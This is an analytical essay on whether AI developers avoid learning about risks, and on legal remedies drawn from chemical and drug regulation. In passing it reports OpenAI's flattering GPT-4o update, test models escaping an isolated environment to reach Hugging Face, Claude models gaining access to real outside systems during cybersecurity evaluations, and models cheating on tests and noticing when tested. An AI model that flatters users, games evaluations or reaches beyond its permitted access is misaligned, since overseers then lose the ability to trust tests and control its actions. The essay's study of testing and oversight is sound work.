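Wagner expects companies to avoid research when the harm is hard to trace and the remedy is expensive, conditions that AI only partly meets.

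OpenAI faces more than a dozen lawsuits over deaths and other harm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications*. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI and other companies say that chatbots helped users plan suicide or drew them into delusions. Suicide and delusions have many causes, so a family may struggle to prove that a chatbot made the difference. But a chatbot conversation leaves a transcript, a kind of evidence that people poisoned by leaded gasoline didn't have. Harm to people who never used the product is much harder to trace. Someone who loses a job to AI, or whose hospital suffers a cyberattack that a model made easier, may never learn which company's model was involved.

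AI companies also have less legal protection than social media companies. Section 230, a 1996 U.S. law, shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) reports that legal experts do not think the law covers AI models, which create their own content. This should push developers toward testing, since victims have a better chance of winning lawsuits. But Olson adds that large penalties take years to arrive, and a product can spread across the world before then.

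Stopping or delaying a model is expensive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. It must pay much of this even if it uses little computing, so a finding that kept a model off the market would hurt its finances. The cost of a test is a weaker excuse for not running it, since the company had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026.

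Employees who own stock may dislike bad news for the same reason. In Bénabou's model of groupthink, such people find bad news harder to face when their colleagues deny it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, gives an expected price of $70 to $78 per share, which helps stockholders see how much bad news could cost them.

Anthropic's structure somewhat weakens the financial motive to avoid learning about risks. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects, and trustees with no financial stake will choose most of its directors. Some employees have also pledged shares to charity, so they would personally lose less if the share price fell. But thezvi points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees.

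If AI companies avoided learning about risks, outsiders would have trouble detecting it. Hiscott argues that developers do a large fraction of AI safety research and have become more secretive about the results. Academics are not fully independent either. She cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for or received funding from large technology companies. But her argument rests on incentives and the history of the tobacco industry, and she does not identify a test that an AI company refused to run.

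### Less time for testing

A company can also avoid an unwelcome finding by giving testers too little time. In July 2026, some pre-release model testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers often share a single connection to the model with capped usage.

Both limits matter most for rare behavior. Suppose that a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 conversations. The chance that testers will see it at least once depends on how many conversations they can run:

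| Conversations tested | Chance of seeing the behavior |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A clean report after 2,000 conversations would therefore give almost no reassurance about this behavior, although the company could truthfully say that outside experts had tested the model and found nothing.

It is unclear how much test periods have shrunk. Axios relied on testers' impressions, and company staff may test a model for longer than outsiders do. Short test periods are also not entirely new. Fortune (2024) later reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its 2024 launch.

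A developer might keep tests short because it is racing a rival or because it fears the results. A developer in a race would probably hurry every test, including those that could only bring good news. If it spent months measuring how well a model writes software and three days testing whether it helps people make weapons, haste would be a less convincing explanation. An investigator would need each test's start and end dates.

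Outside testers may also learn not to push for tests that a company would find awkward. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily and so "you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator who asks for an extra month of testing might lose access to the next model, even if the company has made no threat.

More time before release would not solve every problem. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, argues that evaluators should test models during training, because a dangerous model could do harm before its release. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, happened while OpenAI was testing its own models for safety.

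### Will Meta's losses discourage research?

Days after juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles ruled against Meta, Vanian (2026) reported for CNBC in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that Meta had begun clamping down on its research teams after Frances Haugen's leak. Newer companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, by Vanian's account, invested heavily in researchers who studied how AI affects users and published their findings. Those companies must now ask whether it is in their interest to keep funding such research or suppress it.

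If lawsuits do deter research, they should deter some kinds more than others. A survey of lonely teenagers who talk to a model every night could be much more useful to a plaintiff's lawyer than a measurement of how often the model flatters people, which is weak evidence about whether it hurt a particular plaintiff. Companies would then keep studying their models but stop studying their users. *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* (Eberly) summarizes the CNBC report and notes that much less is public about how AI products affect people in everyday use than about how models behave. Researchers cited in the report worried that companies were neglecting the effects on people, especially children.

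This imbalance existed before the verdicts, so they cannot have caused it. Model behavior is also easier to study than effects on users. A developer can run a million test conversations overnight, while a study of how chatbots affect loneliness takes months and needs volunteers and a comparison group.

Companies could also conclude from the verdicts that they should study harms, fix them and tell people about them, because a developer that did so would have a better story for jurors than Meta did. This is easier when the fix is cheap. A company that expected to find a fault it couldn't repair would have more reason to conclude that it shouldn't investigate.

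Olson put Meta's recent penalties and settlements at $42 billion as of October 2026, including a $25 billion penalty that Meta expects to overturn on appeal. Olson expects records of internal warnings and tests to shape verdicts against AI companies too, but does not report that any of them has dropped a study for this reason. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, a legal commentary, cites reporting that AI companies are already considering what product liability suits could mean for them. A company that worries about such suits might test more, test less or change what its employees write down.

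### Reasons to think companies do look

AI developers have published findings that embarrass them. In 2026 Anthropic reported how often Claude was sycophantic, or told people what they wanted to hear, when they asked it for personal guidance. The software developer Willison quotes the results, in which an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Willison posted them on May 3, less than six weeks after the verdicts against Meta, so the verdicts at least did not deter Anthropic from publishing. But the researchers had presumably begun the work before the verdicts, and they did not measure what happened to the people who followed Claude's advice.

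Some alarming publications do little harm to the companies that release them. Hiscott mentions a cynical theory that AI leaders emphasize risk so that regulators will see them as the only people who can manage it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of a lobbying strategy "based on fear-mongering." Whether or not the accusation is fair, a warning that future AI could be dangerous may make a company look important as well as responsible. Admitting that its current product gives bad relationship advice offers much less commercial benefit, so it is better evidence of candor.

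Safety research also improves products. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or attacks the wrong computer, and a developer can often correct a fault by retraining the model. Testing is more worthwhile when faults are cheap to fix, so developers have a selfish reason to look for faults that annoy customers. That reason is weaker for harms that customers enjoy or that fall on other people.

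Developers also let some outsiders examine their models. Anthropic lists METR and government institutes in Britain and the United States among the organizations that have tested its models. It also says it shares "some" of its research on emerging risks, which leaves open what it does not share.

Some risks are still very hard to measure. Chan says that models increasingly cheat on tests and notice when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well in an evaluation may not behave well elsewhere. Standard tests also become less useful as models improve. If every model scores 95%, the scores no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, and companies may have trained their models on the test. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that to build a harder test of hacking ability, he would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws. One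 flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Kehoe and his employers also benefited from a question that seemed hard to answer, so investigators should check whether anyone tried to answer it. A developer that pays people to invent better tests is plainly not using the difficulty as an excuse. Sometimes outsiders show that an ordinary test would have worked. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) rewrote exam questions about dangerous chemistry as the kind of request that someone building a weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with about half of them, while three other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complied with fewer than 15%.

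Bowen and colleagues did this without access to versions of the models that lacked safeguards, so OpenAI could easily have run a similar test, and may have. Bowen and colleagues complain that most companies reported either what a model could do without its safeguards or how well the safeguards worked, but seldom both. A company that left a result out of its public report may still have had it.

Haste and mistakes probably explain many of the remaining gaps. Developers grow quickly, release often and divide work among teams and contractors, who may each assume another has checked. Three episodes show how hard it is to tell such mistakes from deliberate avoidance.

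### OpenAI's missing test for sycophancy

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw it on April 28. Four days later, the company explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

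OpenAI's update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company thinks the update's changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its usual evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call."

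OpenAI had some grounds for suspicion, because employees had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model. But by OpenAI's account, its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some worried more about changes in tone and style. Whoever approved the launch may not have connected these vague complaints with a known risk.

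A test was probably feasible, since OpenAI began adding one to its release process right after the withdrawal. The company had also had several chances to add one earlier, because it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

The launch shows that managers gave the testers' doubts too little weight, but there is no sign that anyone avoided the answer, for example by refusing a proposal to test for sycophancy. OpenAI also says that it used its evaluations of deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) more to track progress than to block a launch. This suggests that the company generally treated a model's everyday behavior as less serious than criminal misuse, rather than that it particularly feared learning about flattery.

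OpenAI also probably had little to gain from ignorance. Restoring the earlier version took about a day, so a bad result before launch would have done little more than delay the release. However, the flattering version was popular with the users who tried it, and a manager who wanted to please them might have preferred not to know why.

All of this comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in the episode looking like an oversight rather than a decision. Its admission that it had no test for sycophancy is credible because it is embarrassing. Its claim that testers did not flag sycophancy is more convenient for the company, and could be checked against the testers' notes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the episode with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement" of risks, which makes the lack of a test harder to excuse. On the current evidence this looks like negligence, but it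 would be closer to recklessness if the person who approved the launch understood that "slightly off" might mean sycophancy.

### Anthropic's unread transcripts

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model tries to break into the computers of invented companies. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of outside organizations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

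Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Anthropic says neither company knew this until the review.

The search was quick once somebody thought of it. Anthropic began on a Thursday and had identified all three incidents by Friday. Finding them by chance would have been much harder, because they involved only six runs, or about one in 23,500. An employee reading transcripts at random would have needed to read more than 15,000 to have an even chance of finding one of the six.

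It is unclear whether anyone at Anthropic suspected, before July 21, that a model might have reached the internet. In five of the six runs, the model eventually concluded that its target was real, and Anthropic's reviewers could see this in the transcripts, which the company already had. If an employee read one of those transcripts in the spring and a manager told her to drop the matter, the company chose not to know, or concealed what it knew. If nobody read them, the fault is closer to negligence. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. A record of who opened which transcript, and when, would help settle the question.

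Anthropic's conduct after July 21 counts in its favor. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first signs of trouble. It sent notices to all three organizations the following Monday and published its findings that Thursday. Neither of the two organizations it reached had noticed anything, so the company might have kept quiet without being caught. It also began arranging an independent review by METR, with access to all the transcripts.

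But by July 23, a bad finding had become easier for Anthropic to accept. A competitor had already admitted something similar, and Anthropic used its own report to argue that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Refusing to look had also become harder to defend. The same search in May would have revealed a problem that no other developer had admitted, so what Anthropic did in July is only indirect evidence of what it would have done in May.

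### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. It cited four anonymous sources, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, which quotes the article. Tom Cunningham, a member of the economic research team, had left in September. He told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member had also left. Cunningham declined to comment to Wired.

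OpenAI denies suppressing research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team's analysis covers possible disruptions as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to employees that his view on hard subjects "is not that we shouldn't talk about them." He argued that OpenAI is more than a research institution because it puts AI into the world, so people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes.

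Kwon's argument could mean that OpenAI should publish bad news together with a plan for dealing with it, or that it should hold bad news back until it has a plan. Friedlander answered a complaint about missing research by describing how much research OpenAI does, as Meta did when it cited its 180 studies of virtual reality. That reply would be relevant if someone had alleged that OpenAI gave up on economics research, but nobody had.

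According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs and is known for his skill at damage control. Lehane therefore has both an interest in favorable findings and authority over the people who produce them, but this does not show that he used that authority. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until October 2024, had also complained that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him because the company had become so prominent and reviewed its output from so many angles.

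Even if Wired's sources are right, they describe a disclosure problem. A company that studies job losses and keeps the results private still knows about them. It would be choosing ignorance if it also stopped the studies, or if economists who expected never to publish bad findings gave up looking for them. Evidence is missing on whether OpenAI refused or abandoned any study, rather than only withholding the results. Research proposals, first drafts and reviewers' comments would show this.

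Fear of regulation or bad publicity is a more plausible motive here than fear of lawsuits, because someone who loses a job to automation would struggle to sue the company that trained the model. Anthropic, by contrast, has told investors it is committed to studying economic disruption, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports a $200 million commitment to work with governments on the subject. This suggests a large developer can afford the research. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work, so a finding of heavy job losses would embarrass Anthropic less than it would OpenAI.

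### Have shares or lawsuits changed what companies study?

As of December 2026, there seems to be no public evidence that stock ownership or fear of liability changed what an AI developer chose to study. The argument that they did rests on incentives and on what happened at Meta. Departures are weak evidence because employees leave for many reasons, and even someone who leaves over a publishing dispute may never have had a study refused. Thezvi thinks that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If so, that is evidence of how Anthropic wants to appear to investors, who are a different audience from its researchers.

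Researchers could test whether owning shares discourages employees from studying risks. OpenAI and Anthropic both spent 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public. If ownership has this effect, studies of harm to users should become rarer after the sale, compared with studies of what the models can do. Employees who have pledged most of their shares to charity should also propose more studies with potentially unwelcome results than colleagues who have kept theirs, although people who give away stock may have been more inclined to propose such studies from the start.

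Researchers could also check whether OpenAI studied suicidal or delusional users less often after families began to sue, and whether developers that had not been sued did the same. Published papers would be a poor measure, because a company worried about being sued might do more research but publish less of it. Lists of the studies employees proposed, with the date and reason each time a manager rejected one, would be more useful.

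## Rules that make finding out worth more than not knowing

In the worked example, a company expects to make $94 million if it sells its product untested, and $78 million if it pays $2 million for a test and withdraws the product when the test shows harm. A rule can get the company to test by closing that $16 million gap or by requiring the test. Some rules widen the gap instead, including one that Congress wrote to get risks disclosed.

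### Asking only for what a company already knows

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the general U.S. law on chemicals, requires companies that make, import, process or distribute a chemical to tell the Environmental Protection Agency immediately if they obtain information suggesting that it poses a substantial risk. EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 days. A company that has obtained no such information has nothing to report under this section.

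Without a duty to report bad results, a company that intended to sell the product whatever the result could test it, file away a bad report and expect $92 million. Testing would cost it only the $2 million price of the test. If the company must report a bad result, and regulators or victims then force the product off the market, it can expect $78 million after testing, so testing costs it $16 million. The duty makes bad results harder to hide, but it also makes testing eight times as expensive for the company.

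EPA (2003) tried to make ignorance a weaker excuse in its guidance on the duty. The guidance treats a company as having obtained any information that a prudent company in the same position would have. It also treats information as obtained once any employee who can appreciate its significance has it, so a company gains less by dividing knowledge among its staff. But only the duty itself binds companies, according to EPA's frequent questions page, *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*. A prudent company might also know the published research but not the result of a test that nobody has run.

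The reporting duty did not even bring in everything companies knew. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin, 2010) reports that when EPA offered much lower penalties in 1996 for past failures to report, companies handed over 11,000 studies. The companies already had these results, so this is evidence of nondisclosure, not strategic ignorance.

The same law let EPA order tests, but EPA first had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to large amounts of it. Writing such an order could take two to ten years. Lin, writing before Congress strengthened this power in 2016, reported that since 1979 EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals it knew of at the start.

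### Requiring a test before sale

The most direct remedy is to forbid the sale of a product until its maker has tested it. In the worked example, the company under this rule earns nothing without the test and expects $78 million with it. Nobody has to prove why a company might have preferred not to test, because it can no longer sell the product untested.

In 1984, drugs and pesticides, which the law required companies to test, had much better safety data than other chemicals. A testing requirement also mattered in a more recent lawsuit, in which families claimed that GSK's anti-nausea drug Zofran had caused birth defects and GSK answered that there was no evidence of this. According to *How Litigation Imports Foreign Regulation*, the families' case came to depend on animal studies that the defendants had run to satisfy Japanese regulators and had given to the Japanese health ministry in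 the 1990s. Signs of a possible effect in animals do not prove that the drug harmed any child, but without Japan's requirement these studies might not have existed.

The European Union went further in 2006 with a program called REACH. Companies must register almost every chemical they make or import at a ton or more a year, including chemicals that have been on the market for decades. Above ten tons, they must also assess the chemical's dangers to health and the environment.

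Voluntary testing has done worse. In 1998 EPA asked companies to volunteer basic safety data on the chemicals they produced in the largest amounts. Lin reports that by 2007 EPA had received final submissions for only about half of the chemicals companies had agreed to cover. In most cases companies ran no new tests and sent unpublished data they already had or estimates from models.

A testing requirement fails when the company can satisfy it with a bad test. Suppose the company chooses a test that costs the same $2 million but misses half of all harmful products. The company would withdraw the product only 10% of the time, and victims of the harmful products the test missed would still rarely win in court.

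| Test the company runs | Company expects | Society expects |
|---|---|---|
| Finds every harmful product | $78 million | $78 million |
| Finds half of them | $85 million | $58 million |
| Finds none of them | $92 million | $38 million |

Regulators can prevent some of this by specifying the test in detail. Lin objects that uniform tests waste money on some chemicals and are inadequate for others. Even careful requirements miss some risks, because studies for approval are often too short and too small to reveal them all. The makers of Vioxx, a painkiller, and Prozac, an antidepressant, had to test them extensively before sale, and both drugs still led to lawsuits over serious risks.

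### Making the untested company disprove the harm

Wagner's 1997 proposal would leave companies free to sell untested products but change what happens in court. A panel of scientists would set a minimum amount of testing. If a company had done less than that, and someone exposed to its product developed a serious illness that the product might plausibly cause, the court would presume that the product caused the illness unless the company proved otherwise. A company that had run a comprehensive set of tests and found its product safe would be immune from lawsuits over such illnesses. A company that had done only the minimum would face the ordinary rules. Companies would get five to ten years' notice before the rules took effect.

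If the presumption raised victims' chance of winning against an untested product from 10% to 80%, the company would expect to make only $52 million without the test, so it would do better to test. Testing would be the better choice at any chance above about 37%.

The rule's weak point is the minimum testing it requires. Until a panel existed, Wagner would have accepted one or two short laboratory studies. Suppose two such studies cost $200,000 and cannot detect a disease that takes 20 years to appear. A company that ran them would escape the presumption, victims would again win 10% of the time, and the company would expect to make $93.8 million, almost as much as if it had done nothing. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on which tests the panel chooses. Immunity for comprehensive testing would not tempt this company either, because it would save at most $6 million in damages.

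The legal scholar Margaret Berger proposed a similar rule. An injured person could recover damages if the company had failed to develop the information needed to judge the risk, unless the company could show that its product did not cause the injury. Lin points out that victims would still have to work out which of the hundreds of chemicals around them to blame. He adds that if courts accepted any plausible link, companies might face an unmanageable number of lawsuits and pay for illnesses they did not cause. This is a serious problem for common diseases, since a company can rarely prove what caused one person's cancer. Wagner's version limits the problem because a company can escape the presumption by testing.

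No court seems to have adopted the rule in full, but some have come close. In *Elam v. Alcolac* (1988), a Missouri appeals court sided with people living near a chemical plant, even though their proof of causation was weak. The company had vented toxic chemicals for years without recording what it released or when. The court reasoned that the company's own conduct had made the proof impossible.

### Suing over the missing test

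Wagner's rule applies only after someone falls ill and sues. Lin would let states sue earlier by treating the missing test as a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as clean water or open roads. A state attorney general would ask a judge to make the manufacturer of an untested chemical test it or stop selling it in the state. The state would not have to prove that the chemical had hurt anyone. Courts have long accepted that a risk can be a nuisance, as when someone stores explosives in a city or keeps a pond where malarial mosquitoes breed.

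States have brought public nuisance suits against makers of handguns and lead paint, mostly without success. Many courts held that the makers no longer controlled the guns or the paint and so could not end the nuisance. Lin replies that a manufacturer always controls whether it tests its product. That answers the objection about control, but some of those courts also worried that nuisance suits would let plaintiffs get around the normal rules of product liability, and his proposal raises the same concern. He acknowledges that his theory goes beyond the precedents.

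This approach also gives companies little reason to test before a state sues. If there is a 30% chance that a judge orders the test early enough to prevent any harm, a company that waits expects $89.2 million, well above the $78 million it would get by testing at once. Even if the order were certain, the company would lose nothing by waiting, because the judge does not fine it for having skipped the test. Lin prefers orders to damages and expects states to choose their targets carefully, since they have few lawyers for such cases. The approach would therefore suit a few worrying chemicals better than a whole industry.

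### A court-ordered study

The remedy with the best real example grew out of a lawsuit over dead cattle. Lahav's *The Knowledge Remedy* recounts that Earl Tennant, a West Virginia farmer, sued the chemical company DuPont in 1999 because he suspected that the foaming creek on his farm, which ran past the company's landfill, had killed his cattle. Discovery revealed that DuPont had dumped C8, a chemical it used to make Teflon, into the landfill and had also released it into the Ohio River.

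DuPont learned in the 1980s that C8 might cause cancer, and it moved women who might become pregnant away from it. In meetings, managers discussed the risks but decided not to study them further because C8 was so useful and lucrative. If this account is right, it is a clear case of strategic ignorance, because DuPont recorded its suspicion, decided not to investigate and stated why.

People whose drinking water contained C8 sued in 2001. They could not prove much, because the evidence on birth defects came from seven exposed workers, two of whom had children with defects. Only one laboratory could measure C8 in blood, and DuPont controlled it. The trial judge ordered DuPont to pay for blood tests, but an appeals court reversed the order because each side normally pays to prove its own case.

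DuPont eventually settled and agreed to spend $107 million on a study of the community by independent scientists whom it and the residents chose together. If the scientists found a "probable link" between C8 and a disease, DuPont would no longer dispute that C8 could cause it. If they found none, the residents would give up their claims. The scientists collected blood and information from about 69,000 people and found such a link for some of the diseases they examined. About 3,500 people then sued over their own illnesses.

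Lahav wants judges to order such studies even when the company does not agree. She would limit this to cases where the plaintiffs have evidence of wrongdoing, such as a company putting them in danger, but cannot prove their case because nobody had a reason to produce the missing knowledge. Wagner has since built on the idea, arguing that companies should have to investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

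In the worked example, suppose that judges ordered a study in 30% of the cases where a product was harmful, and that victims always won afterward. Victims would then win 37% of all such cases. A company that had not tested would expect to make about $78 million before paying for any study, so it would have no reason to prefer ignorance. But if the judgments came 20 years later, the company would still expect to make about $94 million at the 7% discount rate used earlier.

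Lahav makes the same objection to her own proposal. Companies might decide it is better to wait until a judge makes them test, and the study would further delay any payment to victims. According to one analysis she cites, DuPont earned more by polluting than it later paid out, which supports this worry. She therefore prefers Wagner's rule and offers hers as second best because courts have not adopted a general duty to test.

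In *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal* (2020), Schachtman argues that Lahav assumes what she needs to prove, because she cannot know that a product injured the plaintiffs if nobody can show that it did. He also disputes that plaintiffs cannot afford research. Researchers can search the national health records of Denmark or Sweden fairly cheaply, and plaintiffs' lawyers have funded studies in many cases, sometimes secretly.

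The first criticism misses the main point, because a study is useful when nobody knows the answer, and it may clear the company, as the DuPont agreement allowed. The second criticism is right for drugs, since health records show who took them, but wrong for C8, because no doctor recorded how much of it was in a patient's water.

John Goldberg raises a harder legal problem in his review of Lahav's article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Courts give remedies to people who have proved a wrong, and these plaintiffs need the study because they have not yet proved one. The nearest precedent is medical monitoring, in which a company pays for check-ups for people it has exposed to a toxin. But judges order monitoring when they already know that the substance can cause disease. Goldberg concludes that Lahav may be arguing for a new right rather than a new remedy. A legislature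 could create a new right more easily than a judge could.

### Protecting companies that audit themselves

Some companies avoid investigating because the report could later help a regulator or a plaintiff. Lawmakers can reduce this fear by lowering penalties for companies that report their own problems, or by keeping internal audits out of court.

The 11,000 studies from 1996 are good evidence that lower penalties work on companies that already have bad results, but not that companies will run new tests. In the worked example, a company that tests and voluntarily withdraws a harmful product still expects $78 million, even if it pays no penalty.

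Keeping audits secret makes testing less expensive for the company, but still not profitable. If victims could never see a bad test result, the company could sell the product anyway, but it would still have paid $2 million for the test. If it did test, it would know about the harm and have no financial reason to withdraw the product. Society would get $38 million, slightly less than without the test.

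Secrecy could help in other situations, such as when a company is willing to make a $10 million repair but fears that a plaintiff's lawyer would quote its engineers' first alarmed emails out of context. Keeping an audit confidential only if it led to a prompt repair would help that company without rewarding one that ignored what its audit found.

Broad protection can keep evidence out of court, as DuPont's case shows. In internal emails, its lawyers complained that the company had kept increasing its releases of C8 despite its commitments to reduce them. The West Virginia courts let the residents use the emails because DuPont had waived its right to keep them confidential. If the law had protected every internal discussion of risk, the residents would have lost some of the evidence that pushed DuPont to settle.

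### Outside evaluators with access

Another approach is to give an independent evaluator access to the product and the company's records, so that the evaluator can investigate even if the company doesn't want to know. In the worked example, the company would be $14 million better off with an evaluator who never found anything than with one who found every harmful product. If the company chooses and pays the evaluator, it has a strong incentive to pick a lenient one.

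An evaluator's formal independence matters less than who can hire her, fire her and refuse her access. In the 1920s, GM paid for a study by a government bureau and still gained control over what the bureau published. DuPont also paid for the C8 study, but it shared the choice of scientists with the residents and agreed in advance on what each result would mean.

The legal scholar Mary Lyndon proposed a more complete separation between paying for research and controlling it. A tax on the chemical industry would fund research under a federal plan, and a company would repay the fund if a study found its chemical harmful. Lin thinks that companies are better placed to test their own products and that Congress would be unlikely to pass the tax. The objection about testing is weaker if companies must give their information to the researchers.

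Inspections can also become routine and miss the important question. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, regulators and operators in Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures while strategically overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge." An evaluator who only checks whether a company followed its own plan could make the same mistake.

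### Treating the danger as present until someone rules it out

A last approach reverses the Kehoe rule, under which a company sells its product normally until someone proves harm. The company must instead take the precautions a harmful product would need, until a test shows they are unnecessary.

Suppose these precautions cost $30 million and prevent all the harm. If the company doesn't test, it must take them, so it earns $70 million. If it tests, it needs them only in the 20% of cases where the product is harmful, so it expects to earn $92 million. Testing now raises the company's expected earnings by $22 million. Testing is more profitable than not testing if the precautions cost more than $2.5 million.

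A company with only a reporting duty gains nothing from learning that its product is safe, because it was going to sell the product anyway. Here, that finding saves the company $30 million.

The approach fails if no evidence can rule the danger out. Touart, a doctor who in 1925 wanted proof that leaded gasoline was not poisonous, was asking for something no study can provide. A workable rule has to specify in advance which result would be good enough. It also has to limit the dangers it covers, since a company cannot take precautions against every imaginable hazard. A reasonable trigger would be a specific warning sign, such as sick workers or a result close to a known threshold.

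### Which AI rules use which remedy

Most of the new rules for frontier AI developers are reporting duties, testing requirements or promises about outside evaluators.

| Measure | Type of remedy | How it could fail | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Required testing | Developers design many of the tests themselves | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Reporting duty, plus a duty to publish and follow a safety plan | A developer writes a weak plan or does not discover incidents | In force |
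| New York's RAISE Act | Reporting duty and safety plan | As in California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Outside audits | Auditors check paperwork and not models | Audits from 2028 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Evaluators with access | The company limits access or ends it | Promised in September 2026 |
| OpenAI's "cannot rule out" decision | Danger treated as present | The company changes its own rule | Applied in August 2026 |

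The EU AI Act avoids the mistake in section 8(e). As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. They can't avoid these duties by not looking for danger, because the duties depend on the amount of computing used, which developers know because they have to pay for it. A developer that believes its model is an exception has to make the case for it.

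The threshold is a rough guide to danger, and a smaller model may be risky too. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but Kierans and colleagues find it unclear what would lead the Commission to do so. The Act gives people who sue no equivalent of Wagner's presumption. A proposed directive on AI liability would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases, but the Commission abandoned it in early 2025.

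California's SB 53 relies more on what a developer already knows. A large developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, so a developer that leaves its test records unread has nothing to report. The law partly makes up for this by requiring developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and by protecting employees who raise concerns. But each developer writes its own plan, so an ambitious plan creates more duties than a vague one. New York's law is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline, which is useful in an emergency but makes no difference to a developer that hasn't looked for incidents.

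Illinois' audits could fill this gap if auditors are allowed to choose what to test and to see the records that nobody has read. Audits that only confirm that a developer followed its published plan will do little to make up for a weak plan.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies, which addresses testers' July 2026 complaint that they got too little time and had to stay on good terms with the developer. Embedded evaluators could see a model before its release, which matters because developers can use a powerful model internally for months. But the promise gives evaluators no legal right to stay. It will be much stronger if the contracts let them choose their own tests, publish without approval and remain when the findings are bad.

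In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on an unreleased model because it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached a critical level of cyber capability. This is the clearest AI example of treating a danger as present. OpenAI could have reasoned as Kehoe did about lead and carried on because it had no proof of such a capability. Its decision meant that uncertainty led to tighter controls, which gave it a reason to run a conclusive evaluation. But OpenAI wrote the rule, judged the evidence and can change its mind, and its competitors do not have to follow the rule.

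Developers that do not test may also be liable under ordinary negligence law. Kierans and colleagues point to a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owners were liable for not carrying a working radio, although few tugboats had one, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could reason similarly about a cheap evaluation that no developer runs. Kierans and colleagues also argue that documenting risks benefits developers by reducing their liability. That may be true when victims can trace the harm, but the worked example suggests that a developer may well do better financially without the documents when nobody can trace it.

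### Choosing a remedy

The best choice depends on why nobody has found out.

1. If an affordable test exists and the product is not yet on sale, legislators should require the test. Someone other than the company should choose the design.
2. If a test can detect only some of the danger, or the risk keeps changing after release, regulators should add evaluators whom the company cannot dismiss.
3. If no test can settle the question soon but there is a specific warning sign, the company should take precautions until the evidence meets a standard set in advance.
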